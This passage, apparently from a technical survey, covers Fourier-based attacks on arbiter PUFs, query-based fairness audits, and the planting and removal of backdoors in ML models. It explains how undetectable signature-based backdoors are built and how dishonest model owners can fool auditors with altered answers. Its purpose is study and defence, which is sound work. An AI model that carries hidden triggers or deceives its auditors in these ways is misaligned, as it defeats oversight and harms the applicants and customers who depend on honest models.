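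For a single chain, the problem is mainly a loose constant. If the chain is long and its weights are normally distributed, sets of up to 25 inputs hold 90% of the Fourier weight, but an attacker needs only the single-input coefficients. These are nearly proportional to the chip's own weights, so a copy that uses only them predicts almost every response once they are estimated accurately. This copy ignores about 36% of the Fourier weight, so the general guarantee for the low-degree algorithm only limits its error rate to about 36%.

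A better constant wouldn't help with four independent chains. For very long chips, the same calculation gives a degree of about 400, so a 64-stage design is too short for its weight to be concentrated on comparatively small sets.

### Complete spectra of small chips

Small chips have few enough challenges that one can compute every coefficient. Friedewald and colleagues did this for simulated arbiter chips with 10 to 18 stages and up to eight chains, using 30 chips for each combination. For four chains and 14 stages, they typically had to include all sets of up to nine inputs to capture 90% of the weight, which is 14,913 of the 16,384 sets, or 91%. A random function also needs sets of up to nine inputs, because its weight is spread evenly over all the sets.

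An attacker could try to pick out the largest coefficients regardless of degree. For the same chips, capturing 90% of the weight requires at least 33% of all parities, compared with about 44% for a random function. At 18 stages, the share is 26% for an XOR of four chains and 42% for an XOR of eight, so by this measure the eight-chain XOR is almost indistinguishable from a random function.

Friedewald and colleagues then tested heavy-coefficient search, looking for coefficients of size at least 0.1. For each number of chains, they used five chips with 10 stages, five with 12 and five with 14. The table gives medians over the 15 chips in each row. The last column refers to quantum sampling, which the next part explains.

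| Chains | Coefficients of size 0.1 or more | Weight they hold | Parities needed for 90% of the weight | Weight found by heavy-coefficient search | Weight found by ideal quantum sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 72.7% | 89 | 73.5% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 40.3% | 716 | 44.5% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5% | 1,415 | 12.3% | 83.2% |

The search found every coefficient above the threshold, but on every chip it also queried every possible challenge at least once. An attacker who does that could get a perfect copy just by storing the responses. The chips were too small to test fairly how the search scales, because each estimate used 8,192 samples and even the largest chip had only 16,384 challenges. The experiment still shows that for four chains there is little for the search to find. A copy built from 12% of the weight has no useful guarantee of accuracy.

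### Sampling the spectrum with a quantum computer

A quantum computer can sample directly from Parseval's distribution over sets of inputs. It prepares an equal superposition of all inputs, reverses the sign of those where f = −1, applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, and measures. The result is the set S with probability f̂(S)². If f is a parity, one run identifies it.

An ordinary arbiter chip can't accept a superposition of challenges, so quantum sampling can't be used to attack a chip in the field. Only someone who already knows the chip's delays, such as a designer auditing a new design, can program its equation into a quantum computer. That designer can also evaluate the equation on an ordinary computer. Friedewald and colleagues therefore compare quantum sampling with heavy-coefficient search, which is given the same model and may choose its queries.

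In an ideal simulation, quantum sampling found all the coefficients above the threshold with far fewer calls than the number of queries the search made, although each quantum call takes far more resources. The rest of the spectrum was harder to recover because each run returns only one set. For XORs of four chains, 2^n calls, one for each possible challenge, were never enough to find 90% of the weight. At 18 stages, where a chip has only 262,144 challenges, the median number of runs needed to see 90% of the important parities was about 597,000 for four chains and 507,000 for eight.

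The circuits were also too long for the hardware that Friedewald and colleagues modelled. They designed a circuit for the sign-reversal step and estimated its running time from a stored calibration of a quantum processor rather than by running it. At the lowest precision that met their accuracy standard, one call would take 1.18 to 1.55 times as long as the qubits typically keep their phase. An error-corrected machine could run for longer, but even the smallest circuit would need about 70,000 T gates per call, and T gates are resource-intensive on such machines.

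They also tried a *quantum kernel*, which uses a quantum circuit to measure how similar two challenges are. For four chains, the responses looked simpler under this kernel than under the best classical one they tried, by a factor of 1.156. Randomly shuffled responses typically gave a factor of 1.176, so the apparent benefit had nothing to do with the chip. They found no overall quantum advantage for chips of the sizes they tested, but they don't rule one out for other designs or better hardware.

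### Attacks that do not need the spectrum

A spread-out spectrum doesn't make XOR designs secure, because an attacker can use their equation instead of estimating Fourier coefficients. An XOR of four 64-stage chains has more than 10^19 coefficients, but only 260 weights (65 per chain, including a constant) determine all of them.

The 2020 paper by Ganji and colleagues lists several upper bounds on the number of random examples an attacker needs. The table shows their values for this design with an error of 10%, ignoring constant factors.

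| Method | Examples that the bound allows for |
|---|---|
| Low-degree algorithm | 64^1600, or about 10^2890 |
| Perceptron | 2 × 10^10 |
| Any method that finds an XOR of four votes consistent with the examples | 39,000 |

The perceptron is a simple algorithm for learning one weighted vote. It applies here because multiplying out four weighted sums gives a single weighted sum of about 18 million products. The last row comes from a limit on how many different patterns of responses such designs can produce. Neither this limit nor the counting argument for locked circuits provides a fast way to find the copy.

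The figure in the first row is more than 10^2800 times the number of possible challenges. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't guarantee the defender any security. An attacker may need fewer examples, even with the low-degree algorithm.

In practice, neural networks can learn good copies. In *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions*, Aseeri (2020) gave the transformed bits to networks with three hidden layers. On simulated XOR designs with 64 and 128 stages, the networks predicted 99% of responses without noise and at least 96% with noise. They needed up to 55% fewer pairs than earlier attacks and ran on a single processor. According to Aseeri, a previous attack took three days on parallel hardware to break one XOR of seven 128-stage chains. The simulated chips followed the standard equation exactly, so real chips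 could be somewhat harder to predict.

Learning the same function one coefficient at a time would take much more data. Four 64-stage chains have 635,376 parities of exactly four transformed bits, and when the chain weights are normally distributed, these parities together hold roughly 15% of the Fourier weight. A typical coefficient among them is about 0.0005 in size, so distinguishing one from zero takes millions of pairs. A method that fits the 260 chain weights uses every pair to improve all of its estimates at once.

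Ganji and colleagues also argue that an attacker who can choose queries can learn an XOR of log n chains in polynomial time. Their proof assumes that each chain is close to a junta whose size doesn't depend on n, which is not true of all weighted votes. For example, an approximation of a large majority that ignores only a tenth of the inputs is wrong about 10% of the time. The claim might still be true, but it would need a different proof.

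Attacks differ widely in how much data they need, so *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's accuracy together with the number of pairs needed to reach it. An attacker may eventually predict two chips with 95% accuracy, but need data from only a few hundred authentications for one and from millions for the other.

### What a guarantee for the defender would need

Fei and colleagues describe several designs that seemed secure until someone found a better attack. The interpose PUF appeared in 2018 and was broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Fei and colleagues argue that a new design often resists existing attacks only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

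Their alternative measures how much an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn from the observed pairs. They simulate at least a million chips of the same design, group those that agree on all the observed pairs, and check how strongly the chips in each group agree on new challenges. For a three-stage arbiter chip, three observed pairs are enough to predict a fourth response with just over 70% accuracy. With 64 stages, even one observed pair makes other responses slightly predictable, though less so in a feed-forward design, where the result of an early stage sets a later challenge bit.

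This approach doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm, but it works only for small numbers of pairs. After 40 pairs from a design with nearly random responses, a million simulated chips would rarely include two that agree on all 40. Practical attacks on XOR designs use many more pairs. The 260-weight example also shows that an attacker with unlimited computing power could break an XOR design with a modest number of pairs, so any lasting protection has to come from the difficulty of the computation.

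Wang, Xi and Orshansky (2019) base their *lattice PUF* on this kind of difficulty. Manufacturing variation supplies a secret key, and the chip's response is the output of a decryption function that uses the key. The cryptosystem relies on *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. An attacker who could learn to predict the chip's responses from examples could also learn to decrypt, which cryptographers believe is infeasible even with a quantum computer. If this unproved belief is correct, the guarantee also covers learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

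## Auditing fairness and robustness without reconstructing the model

Someone attacking an identification chip needs to predict every response, but an auditor may want only one number, such as the difference between a bank's approval rates for men and women. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) writes three such numbers in terms of the hidden model's Fourier coefficients. Its method, the *Active Fourier Auditor* (AFA), uses queries to look for the large coefficients and computes all three numbers from them.

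### Three properties as sums of coefficients

For yes/no features, the definitions are as follows.

- *Robustness* is the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input flips independently with probability η. A robust model has a low value.
- *Individual fairness* is the same probability when only l of the features can flip, so that the altered input describes a similar person.
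- *Group fairness* is the *parity gap*, the difference between the shares of two protected groups that get the output +1.

On uniform inputs, robustness is simply noise sensitivity, or

½ − ½·Σ r^|S|·f̂(S)², with r = 1 − 2η.

For individual fairness, the exponent counts only the features in S that can flip. (The sum is noise stability, which equals 1 when there is no noise and no output changes, so it is not the probability of a change, although Ajarra and colleagues print it as that.) If only the protected feature can flip, and it always does, individual fairness is that feature's influence.

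To derive the parity gap, let xA be the protected feature and let D(x) again be half the difference between the outputs for xA = +1 and xA = −1. On uniform inputs, the other features have the same distribution in both groups, so the approval rates differ by the average of D. This average is the coefficient on xA alone, and therefore

parity gap = |f̂({A})|.

The influence of xA is the average of D², so the gap can't exceed it. They are equal if the model favours the same group whenever group membership matters. If a model approves members of one group only if they have savings, and members of the other only if they don't, the influence is 1 and the gap is zero.

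### A loan model with three features

Suppose x1 records which of two groups an applicant belongs to, x2 whether the applicant has a clean repayment record, and x3 whether the applicant has savings. The model approves people with a clean record if they also have savings or belong to group +1. Its expansion is

f(x) = −¼ + ¼·x1 + ¾·x2 + ¼·x3 + ¼·x1x2 − ¼·x1x3 + ¼·x2x3 − ¼·x1x2x3.

Half of group +1 has a clean record and gets a loan. In group −1, the quarter with both a clean record and savings gets one. The gap in approval rates is ¼, which is the coefficient on x1. The influence of x1 is also ¼, because group membership changes the decision only for the quarter of applicants with a clean record and no savings.

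The model's noise stability is (1 + 11r + 3r² + r³)/16, where r is the correlation between each input bit and its noisy copy. If each bit flips independently with probability 10%, then r = 0.8 and the stability is 0.764, so the output changes with probability 0.118. If only group membership can flip, again with probability 10%, the output changes with probability 0.025.

### How the auditor works

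AFA has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold τ and run heavy-coefficient search to find the sets whose coefficients have size τ or more.
2. Estimate those coefficients from the model's answers.
3. Square them, multiply each square by the factor for robustness or individual fairness, and add up the results.
4. Compute the parity gap from the coefficients on the empty set and on the protected feature.

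The audit's results depend heavily on τ. On the loan model, the search finds all eight coefficients with τ = 0.2, but only the ¾ on x2 with τ = 0.5. The estimated stability is then 0.45, and the estimated probability of a change is 0.275, more than twice the true value. The search also misses the coefficient on x1, so the audit does not detect the gap.

The auditor can use Parseval's identity to calculate how much weight the search missed. If this weight is W and the estimates are otherwise exact, the estimated probability of a change is too high by at most W/2. But, as in the low-degree algorithm, the sign of the sum of the terms found is a copy of the model with an error rate of at most W. AFA never builds this copy, but its robustness estimate has a good guarantee only when the auditor could build an accurate one, so the absence of a reconstruction step gives the owner little assurance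 that the model will stay confidential.

Estimating noise sensitivity directly from pairs of queries avoids this problem. For example, the product of 50 ANDs has no large coefficients, and its output changes with probability 0.048 when each input bit is flipped independently with probability 0.1%. About 4,600 pairs of queries estimate this to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, whereas AFA finds no coefficients and returns ½. AFA's advantage is that one list of coefficients gives the robustness at every noise level without further queries.

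### How many queries the estimates need

Ajarra and colleagues prove that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough to estimate the parity gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ. They also prove a lower bound on the order of δ/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The two bounds match in their dependence on ε, but the factor δ makes the lower bound weak because the bound shrinks as the auditor demands more certainty.

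The upper bound stated for robustness and individual fairness is much better, on the order of √log(1/δ)/ε, but it can't hold for every model. Suppose a model takes 100 features, and its answer for each possible applicant was fixed in advance by tossing a coin that gives a yes with probability p. If each feature is flipped with probability 10%, the noisy copy is almost always a different applicant, so the output changes with probability close to 2p(1−p). This is 0.420 for p = 0.70 and 0.412 for p = 0.71. An auditor who can estimate robustness to within 0.004 can therefore tell the two coins apart. That takes more than 20,000 answers at 95% confidence, however the auditor picks the queries, while 1/ε is only 250.

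The proof of the better bound leaves out the queries used to search for large coefficients, and it treats pairs of reused examples as independent.

### The experiments

In the version published in 2025, Ajarra and colleagues tested AFA on records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), school students and drug users. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, took the parity gap on the whole dataset as the true value, and averaged over ten runs. The table shows the average error in the estimated parity gap, first for uniform sampling and then for AFA.

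| Records | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.077 → 0.006 | 0.225 → 0.147 | 0.077 → 0.006 |
| Students | 0.132 → 0.030 | 0.225 → 0.147 | 0.077 → 0.006 |
| Drug use | 0.254 → 0.220 | 0.116 → 0.040 | 0.127 → 0.120 |

A third method, which Yan and Zhang published in 2022, rebuilds the model before measuring the gap. It needs a finite list of candidate models, so Ajarra and colleagues could run it only on the COMPAS logistic regression, where its error was 0.312. They also varied the number of queries on that model from 200 to 1,000, and AFA needed the fewest to reach an error near zero. AFA ran faster than the rebuilding method but slower than uniform sampling.

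I would not read too much into these numbers, and neither should an auditor choosing a method.

Two pairs of figures fill five of the nine cells, and the results on two unrelated datasets are identical, which suggests a copying error. The uniform baseline's error is also suspiciously high, since even 200 people, split evenly between the groups, would give an average error of at most about 0.06.

The robustness tests have the same problem. With 1,000 samples from COMPAS, the error of uniform sampling jumps from 0.033 at r = 0.25 to 0.333 at r = 0.30, while AFA's rises from 0.016 to 0.078. But 500 pairs of queries should estimate any such probability to within 0.061 with 95% confidence. Ajarra and colleagues describe the baseline as sampling from the space of features, so it may have measured a different population from the one used to calculate the true value. So the experiments don't show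 that AFA beats a plain sample of real people.

### When an estimate is cheaper than a copy

Estimating the parity gap directly, with an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, takes 738 queries, one for each of 369 people from each group. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features or the complexity of the model.

Estimating the gap from a copy of the model can take far more queries. Ajarra and colleagues prove that the error in the gap is at most the copy's error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. With two equal groups, a 95% accurate copy guarantees the gap to within 0.1. Heavy-coefficient search needed about 100 million queries to build such a copy of the earlier 50-leaf tree. The error can be larger when one group is small, because the copy's mistakes may all fall in that group. If a minority is 5% of the population, a 98% accurate copy can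 get the gap wrong by 0.4.

Reconstructing the model takes fewer queries than estimating the gap directly when the model is simple and the auditor wants high precision. If the auditor knows that the model is a parity of 100 features, it can identify the model with 100 chosen queries and then compute the gap exactly. Estimating the gap directly to within 0.001 takes about 7.4 million queries.

Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a method between these two in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. The auditor submits one person from each group and receives only the differences between the answers. For two groups, each reply is −1, 0 or +1, and the average reply equals the gap regardless of how the auditor pairs people. The auditor keeps a list of comparison functions that fit the replies so far and queries only pairs on which the remaining functions disagree.

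The number of queries an audit needs depends on the *star number* of the candidates. This is the size of the largest set of queries for which some base candidate has, for each query in the set, an alternative that differs from it on that query and no other in the set. If the star number is large, the auditor may have to send every query in the set to rule out the alternatives. If the star number s is finite, on the order of s·log(1/ε) queries are enough when ε is small, which grows far more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

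In Ajarra and Basu's tests, the replies to the new auditor also revealed substantially less about the model than the replies to an auditor that rebuilds it. Ajarra and Basu measure this in bits. For example, replies that cut 1,000 equally likely candidate models to 20 reveal log2(50), or about 5.6 bits. On COMPAS, the new auditor also estimated a linear model's gap more accurately than Yan and Zhang's method, though both errors were below 0.0001.

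### Real features and real populations

The formula for robustness depends on uniform inputs. To handle other distributions, Ajarra and colleagues replace the parities with functions that are uncorrelated under the actual distribution. Parseval's identity still holds for these functions, but the noise formula generally doesn't.

Suppose again that car ownership and car insurance always match, and that a model approves only applicants with both or neither. Flipping each of these two attributes independently with probability 10% breaks the match, and so changes the output, 18% of the time. The formula gives 0%, because every real applicant is approved and the model's only nonzero coefficient is therefore on the constant function. Sampling pairs of original and altered applicants would give the right figure, although some of the altered applicants could not exist.

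The parity gap has a formula that works for any distribution. If a share α of people have xA = +1, the gap is the absolute value of

(E[f·xA] − E[f]·E[xA]) / (4α(1−α)).

The statistical parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates, can be estimated using only averages over random examples from each group, and it includes the effect of proxies. For example, if a model approves exactly the applicants who have savings, and 80% of one group and 50% of the other have them, the gap is 0.3. The influence of group membership is still zero, because changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision.

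Ajarra and colleagues instead calculate the gap from what they call *membership influence*, the probability that two random people from different groups get different outputs. It equals ½ when both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so it doesn't measure unfairness by itself. Their quadratic equation for converting it to the gap, as printed, gives a gap of 1.70 for the three-feature loan model, even though a gap can't exceed 1.

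Continuous features raise the question of how to encode them. An auditor might turn income into three yes/no features: above $20,000, above $40,000 and above $60,000. Only four of the eight combinations are possible, so half of all uniformly random queries would describe impossible incomes. The model's influences would also depend on the cut-offs chosen. Ajarra and colleagues instead extend their uncorrelated functions to numerical features. Estimating the parity gap directly requires no encoding.

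### Owners who treat auditors differently

Even an honest owner may update a model after the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who announces a class of possible replacements, and the auditor must find one with the same parity gap. The number of samples this takes depends on how many different gaps the class can produce. For example, three people, two in one group and one in the other, can receive eight combinations of yes-or-no answers, but these give only five different gaps. The auditor uses the hidden model's answers only to estimate its gap, so the class affects how many people the auditor must sample to compare the replacements.

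A dishonest owner could pass the audit and then deploy a different model that gives the same answers to the people the auditor checked. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this allows in a fixed population. The owner can widen the gap in approval rates by approving rejected members of the favoured group and rejecting approved members of the other. If there are N such people, the auditor checks B people, and the larger group has s members, an owner with a sufficiently flexible model can increase the gap by at least (N − B)/s.

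If a model approves half of each of two 500-person groups, its owner can still create a gap of 0.6 between their approval rates after 200 checks, even if the auditor checks only people whose answers the owner wants to change. With 200 random checks, the gap can reach about 0.8. Keeping it to 0.1 takes 450 perfectly targeted checks or about 900 random ones. With a million applicants, these numbers rise to 450,000 and about 900,000. If the owner is honest, 738 queries are enough for either population. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases for real logistic regressions and neural networks, whose answers could be changed less freely, but larger audits still didn't eliminate the problem.

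The owner can also lie during the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a platform receives all the audit queries at once, computes its real answers, and alters them to match a fair model. If the loan model's owner receives 369 queries about each group, changing about 92 of the 738 answers hides the gap of ¼. The altered answers may contain no inconsistencies, so the auditor can draw conclusions only about the answers received, not about the model that customers face. The proposed defence uses prior knowledge of the task to define which models the auditor could reasonably expect, and checks the answers against them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) also treats the audit as a game that the provider can manipulate.

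An auditor with access to ordinary customer accounts can also repeat some of the official queries through them and compare the answers. If the owner changed 92 of 738 answers, 23 random comparisons have a 95% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. This works only if the owner can't recognize the repeated queries. Heavy-coefficient search is a poor choice here because its pairs of artificial applicants are easier to spot than records of real people.

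Ajarra and Basu's work on bias probes assumes a more limited form of lying, in which the owner corrupts each reply with probability at most p, for some p below ½. The auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common reply. If p = 0.4 and similar queries always have the same true reply, an audit that would otherwise take 100 queries needs about 415 similar queries in place of each one for 95% confidence. In a test on COMPAS with p = 0.4, the error in the gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error for an auditor who rebuilt the model rose from zero to 0.074. The guarantee doesn't cover an owner who answers every audit query from a second, fairer model, because repeating a query then produces the same false reply.

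## Removing backdoors through queries alone

A dishonest owner who shows auditors a fairer model has to tell auditors and customers apart. A *backdoor* makes this unnecessary because everyone gets the same model, which behaves normally except on inputs that carry a secret signal, the *trigger*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the company secretly sells applicants advice on how to guarantee approval by changing a few details.

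### Triggers that testers can't find

Their simplest construction uses parities. Suppose an application has 1,000 yes/no features. The company divides them into 40 groups of 25 and picks a secret parity, even or odd, for each group. If the number of yes answers in every group has the secret parity, the altered model returns the value of one chosen feature. Otherwise it returns the clean model's answer. A random application matches in all 40 groups with probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, so random tests almost never reveal the backdoor. But flipping one feature in each group that doesn't match activates it, so any applicant needs at most 41 changes, including one to the feature that sets the answer.

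Other people can copy this trigger. Anyone who reads the model's code can see the secret signs, and anyone who has about 970 random triggered applications can recover an equivalent rule with linear algebra.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore replace the parities with a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature, and a valid signature triggers the backdoor. The model contains only the public key. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ. Estimates of influences, Fourier coefficients or the parity gap therefore can't expose the backdoor. A tester with unlimited computing time could still find it by trying every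 possible signature.

Someone who reads the altered model's code might notice the signature check but would not learn how to pass it. For one training method, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hide even the existence of the backdoor. The trainer follows the method exactly but draws its random numbers from a rigged distribution. Even someone with all the model's weights and training data could not tell it from a clean one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) plant backdoors in a large class of deep networks so that the clean and altered models have nearly the same distribution. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image classifiers.

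Further training may not remove a backdoor. A trainer can have three identical copies of a network vote on the output, so that a small change to any single weight never changes the result. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights according to the effect of small changes, then leaves the combined network unchanged.

Smoothing over noisy copies of an input removes a backdoor only if the attacker has left the model's answers unchanged on most of the input's neighbours. Suppose a model has 100 binary features, and the attacker changes its answer for every input within 15 flips of one applicant's record. Fewer than one in a trillion inputs are affected. But if each feature flips with probability 10%, a noisy copy of that record stays within the corrupted region 96% of the time, so smoothing returns the attacker's answer.

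### Self-correction by random queries

A defender can avoid a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts *self-correction*, which turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very likely to be right on any given input.

Suppose the true rule is a parity of 100 features and the suspect model f agrees with it on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has corrupted the answer for one applicant, x*. As in the three-query test for parities, the defender picks a random input u, multiplies it by x* to get an input v, and computes f(u)·f(v). For a true parity, this product equals the answer at x*. Since u and v are each uniformly random on their own, f has at most a 1% chance of being wrong on each, wherever the attacker has put the errors. The product is therefore right at least 98% of the time. A majority vote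 over five such products is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, and the defender never learns whether the original answer for x* was corrupt.

*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes Lipton's 1990 self-corrector for any low-degree polynomial. An expert has usually had to find a way to compute a function from its values at random points. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) automates the search and tests it on 80 scientific and machine learning functions.

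Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define what a defence of this kind must achieve. A *mitigator* can query the suspect model and draw random examples with their true labels. It is secure if, for every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, two conditions hold except with negligible probability:

- *Accuracy.* The new model's error rate is at most ε₁.
- *Security.* The new model comes from almost the same distribution whichever suspect model the attacker supplied. This *canonical* distribution depends only on the population.

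Many different models have an error rate below ε₀, and an attacker plants a backdoor by maliciously choosing one of them. A secure mitigator makes that choice irrelevant, so although the new model can still be wrong about some applicants, the attacker can't decide which ones.

The defender can check the suspect model's error rate on random examples. The method also relies on an assumption about the true labels that the defender usually can't verify. Training a new model from scratch would also satisfy the definition, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources.

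### Rebuilding the whole model

The *global* method assumes uniformly random inputs and true labels close to a *Fourier-heavy* function, one whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least τ. By Parseval's identity, there are at most 1/τ² of them. The method has three steps:

1. Run heavy-coefficient search on the suspect model to list the sets with large coefficients.
2. Discard the model's own values for these coefficients, and estimate them again from random examples with true labels.
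3. Add up the terms and use the sign of the sum as the new model.

The suspect model affects only the list, and a backdoor on rare inputs can hardly change it. If two yes/no models differ on a fraction ρ of inputs, each coefficient differs by at most 2ρ, because each disagreement changes the product f(x)·x^S by 2.

The bank's four-leaf decision tree uses 100 features, and its nonzero coefficients all have size ½. An attacker alters it to approve anyone whose features x4 to x23 match a secret pattern. One applicant in 2^20 (about a million) matches, and the original tree would have approved half of these anyway. The table gives the size of every nonzero coefficient in the altered model.

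| Sets | Number of sets | Clean model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree's own four sets | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4999995 |
| Sets of trigger features only, including the empty set | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0.00000095 |
| One of the tree's sets plus trigger features | 4,194,300 | 0 | 0.00000048 |

The backdoor adds more than five million coefficients, all far too small for the search to keep. The search takes about 266,000 queries, as it did for the clean tree. The chance that at least one query sets off the trigger is roughly one in five, but a single odd answer hardly affects an average over more than a thousand pairs. With 163 labelled examples, the defender can then estimate all four coefficients to within ¼ with 95% confidence, which is accurate enough for the new model to match the clean tree on every input.

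In general, the search must keep every coefficient of size 2τ/3 or more and none below τ/2. It then returns the same list for every suspect model whose coefficients are all within τ/3 of their values in the heavy function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues guarantee that the coefficients are this close by requiring that the suspect model and the heavy function each disagree with the true labels at a rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the bank's tree.

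This requirement is stricter than necessary for yes/no models. If both error rates are at most ε₀, the two functions differ on at most a fraction 2ε₀ of inputs, so their coefficients differ by at most 4ε₀. An error rate of τ/12, or 4.2% for the bank's tree, is therefore low enough. The published proof instead bounds the squared differences with Parseval's identity, because it also covers models that return any number between −1 and +1.

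The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and the security parameter s, which controls the chance of failure. The number of labelled examples is on the order of

(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²·(ε₁ − 4ε₀)).

The guaranteed error rate ε₁ must therefore be above 4ε₀, so a suspect model that is wrong 0.1% of the time could lead to a new model that is wrong slightly more than 0.4% of the time. Getting closer to this limit takes more examples.

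The savings can be large for functions of degree log2(n), which include juntas on log2(n) features. With 1,024 features and degree 10, a learner using the low-degree algorithm must compute more than 10^23 averages, whereas the search must find at most 262,144 coefficients. Mitigation takes polynomial time even for these juntas, which are believed to be hard to learn from random examples alone. But the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. In the example above, τ is 1/512, so the published theorem allows one error in 38 million inputs. The weaker condition for yes/no models allows one in 6,144.

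### Correcting one answer at a time

A *local* mitigator corrects the model's answer for one input without rebuilding the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give local mitigators for models that return a number. Their methods work when the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region and the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial.

The parity trick doesn't carry over directly, because subtracting a random point from x* may give a point outside the region. In the linear case, the defender instead draws a random point x and follows the line from x* through x to the boundary. The defender then picks a second point x' on this line, choosing its distance from x* so that x' is also uniformly distributed over the region. The attacker can't have corrupted many such points without making the model inaccurate overall.

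If the points lie at distances r and r' from x* and the model returns y and y', extending the straight line back to x* gives

(r·y' − r'·y) / (r − r').

For example, answers of 6.8 at distance 0.9 and 6.6 at distance 0.8 give 5.0 at x*. The defender repeats this for many lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

However, small errors in the answers become larger errors in the result. If the first answer had been 6.81, the result would have been 4.92, an error eight times as large as the one in that answer. The errors grow more with more features because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. With 100 features, half of all points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x* to the boundary, so r and r' are usually very close. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the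 true label on at least 99% of inputs.

For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a one-variable polynomial through them. Errors then grow much more. With 100 features and degree 2, the theorem allows them to grow by a factor of about four billion.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender must recover the true polynomial from queries alone. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial 1 − |x|² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.1 at 99.5% of points. If a model always returns 0 and the true labels may differ from its outputs by 0.1, a defender who queries it can't tell whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

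| True labels close to | What the defender gets | Queries | Labelled examples | Possible growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy function | New model | polynomial in n, 1/τ, s | see formula above | error rate just over 4ε₀ |
| Linear function | One answer | at most 640s | none | 20n times |
| Linear function with symmetric random noise | One answer | 2s | s | 1 + n·ln(s)/s^(1/4) times |
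| Polynomial of degree d | One answer | s(d+1) | none | 4·(80nd²)^d times |

Both linear methods run in time on the order of s·n, and the polynomial method takes s times a polynomial in n and d. The basic linear method fails with probability at most 4e^(−s), so 3,200 queries give an answer with about 97% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

An attacker can still completely control the basic method's answer within the margin δ. The third method in the table compares the model with labelled examples and subtracts the estimated bias, which prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer. But its guarantee is of little practical use, because the proof's bound on the chance of failure stays above 5% until s reaches about 10^31. Fitting a new linear model takes only on the order of n labelled examples.

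### Which tasks meet the assumption

A mitigator must assume something about the task if it is to take much less work than training from scratch. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a theorem by Feldman that chosen queries reduce a learner's work by at most a constant factor when the learner must handle imperfect labels and every distribution of inputs. This is because the learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer its own queries from the recorded labels.

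Shallow decision trees, juntas and parities are Fourier-heavy. Labels that a bank or hospital assigns with a short checklist might be too if the features were independent and evenly split, but real features seldom are. Weighted votes, a common form of credit score, fit the condition badly even on uniform inputs. In a majority vote of 101 features, the single-feature coefficients are about 0.08 each and together hold 64% of the weight. The rest is spread over an enormous number of smaller coefficients, so no useful threshold separates the coefficients that matter from those that don't.

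The global method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a genuine exception. Suppose the bank's true policy includes refusing applicants who match a known fraud pattern on 20 features. This changes about one decision in two million, so the four-leaf tree still matches nearly all the labels, and the rebuilt model would leave out the fraud rule. A hospital's rebuilt model could lose a rule about a rare disease in the same way.

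The linear methods need labels that follow a linear formula almost exactly. With 100 features, guaranteeing a weekly drug dose to within 5 mg would require both the suspect model and a linear formula to match the true doses to within 0.0025 mg for 99% of patients. Real doses vary far more than this around any linear formula.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* contains proofs but no experiments, and it leaves open whether broader families of functions that suit mitigation are common in real data. Chhotaray and colleagues found that most of the old benchmark circuits for logic locking are unhideable, but this is only indirect evidence on this question, because it doesn't establish that the circuits' less important coefficients are small enough for the mitigation theorem to apply.

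### Defences that read the model

A defender who can inspect the model has other options. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. The attacker chooses the clean model and the input distribution, but the trigger is chosen at random. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by contrast, the attacker does not control the input distribution but may target any input. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for every efficiently learnable class of functions but, under cryptographic assumptions, impossible for polynomial-size circuits in general.

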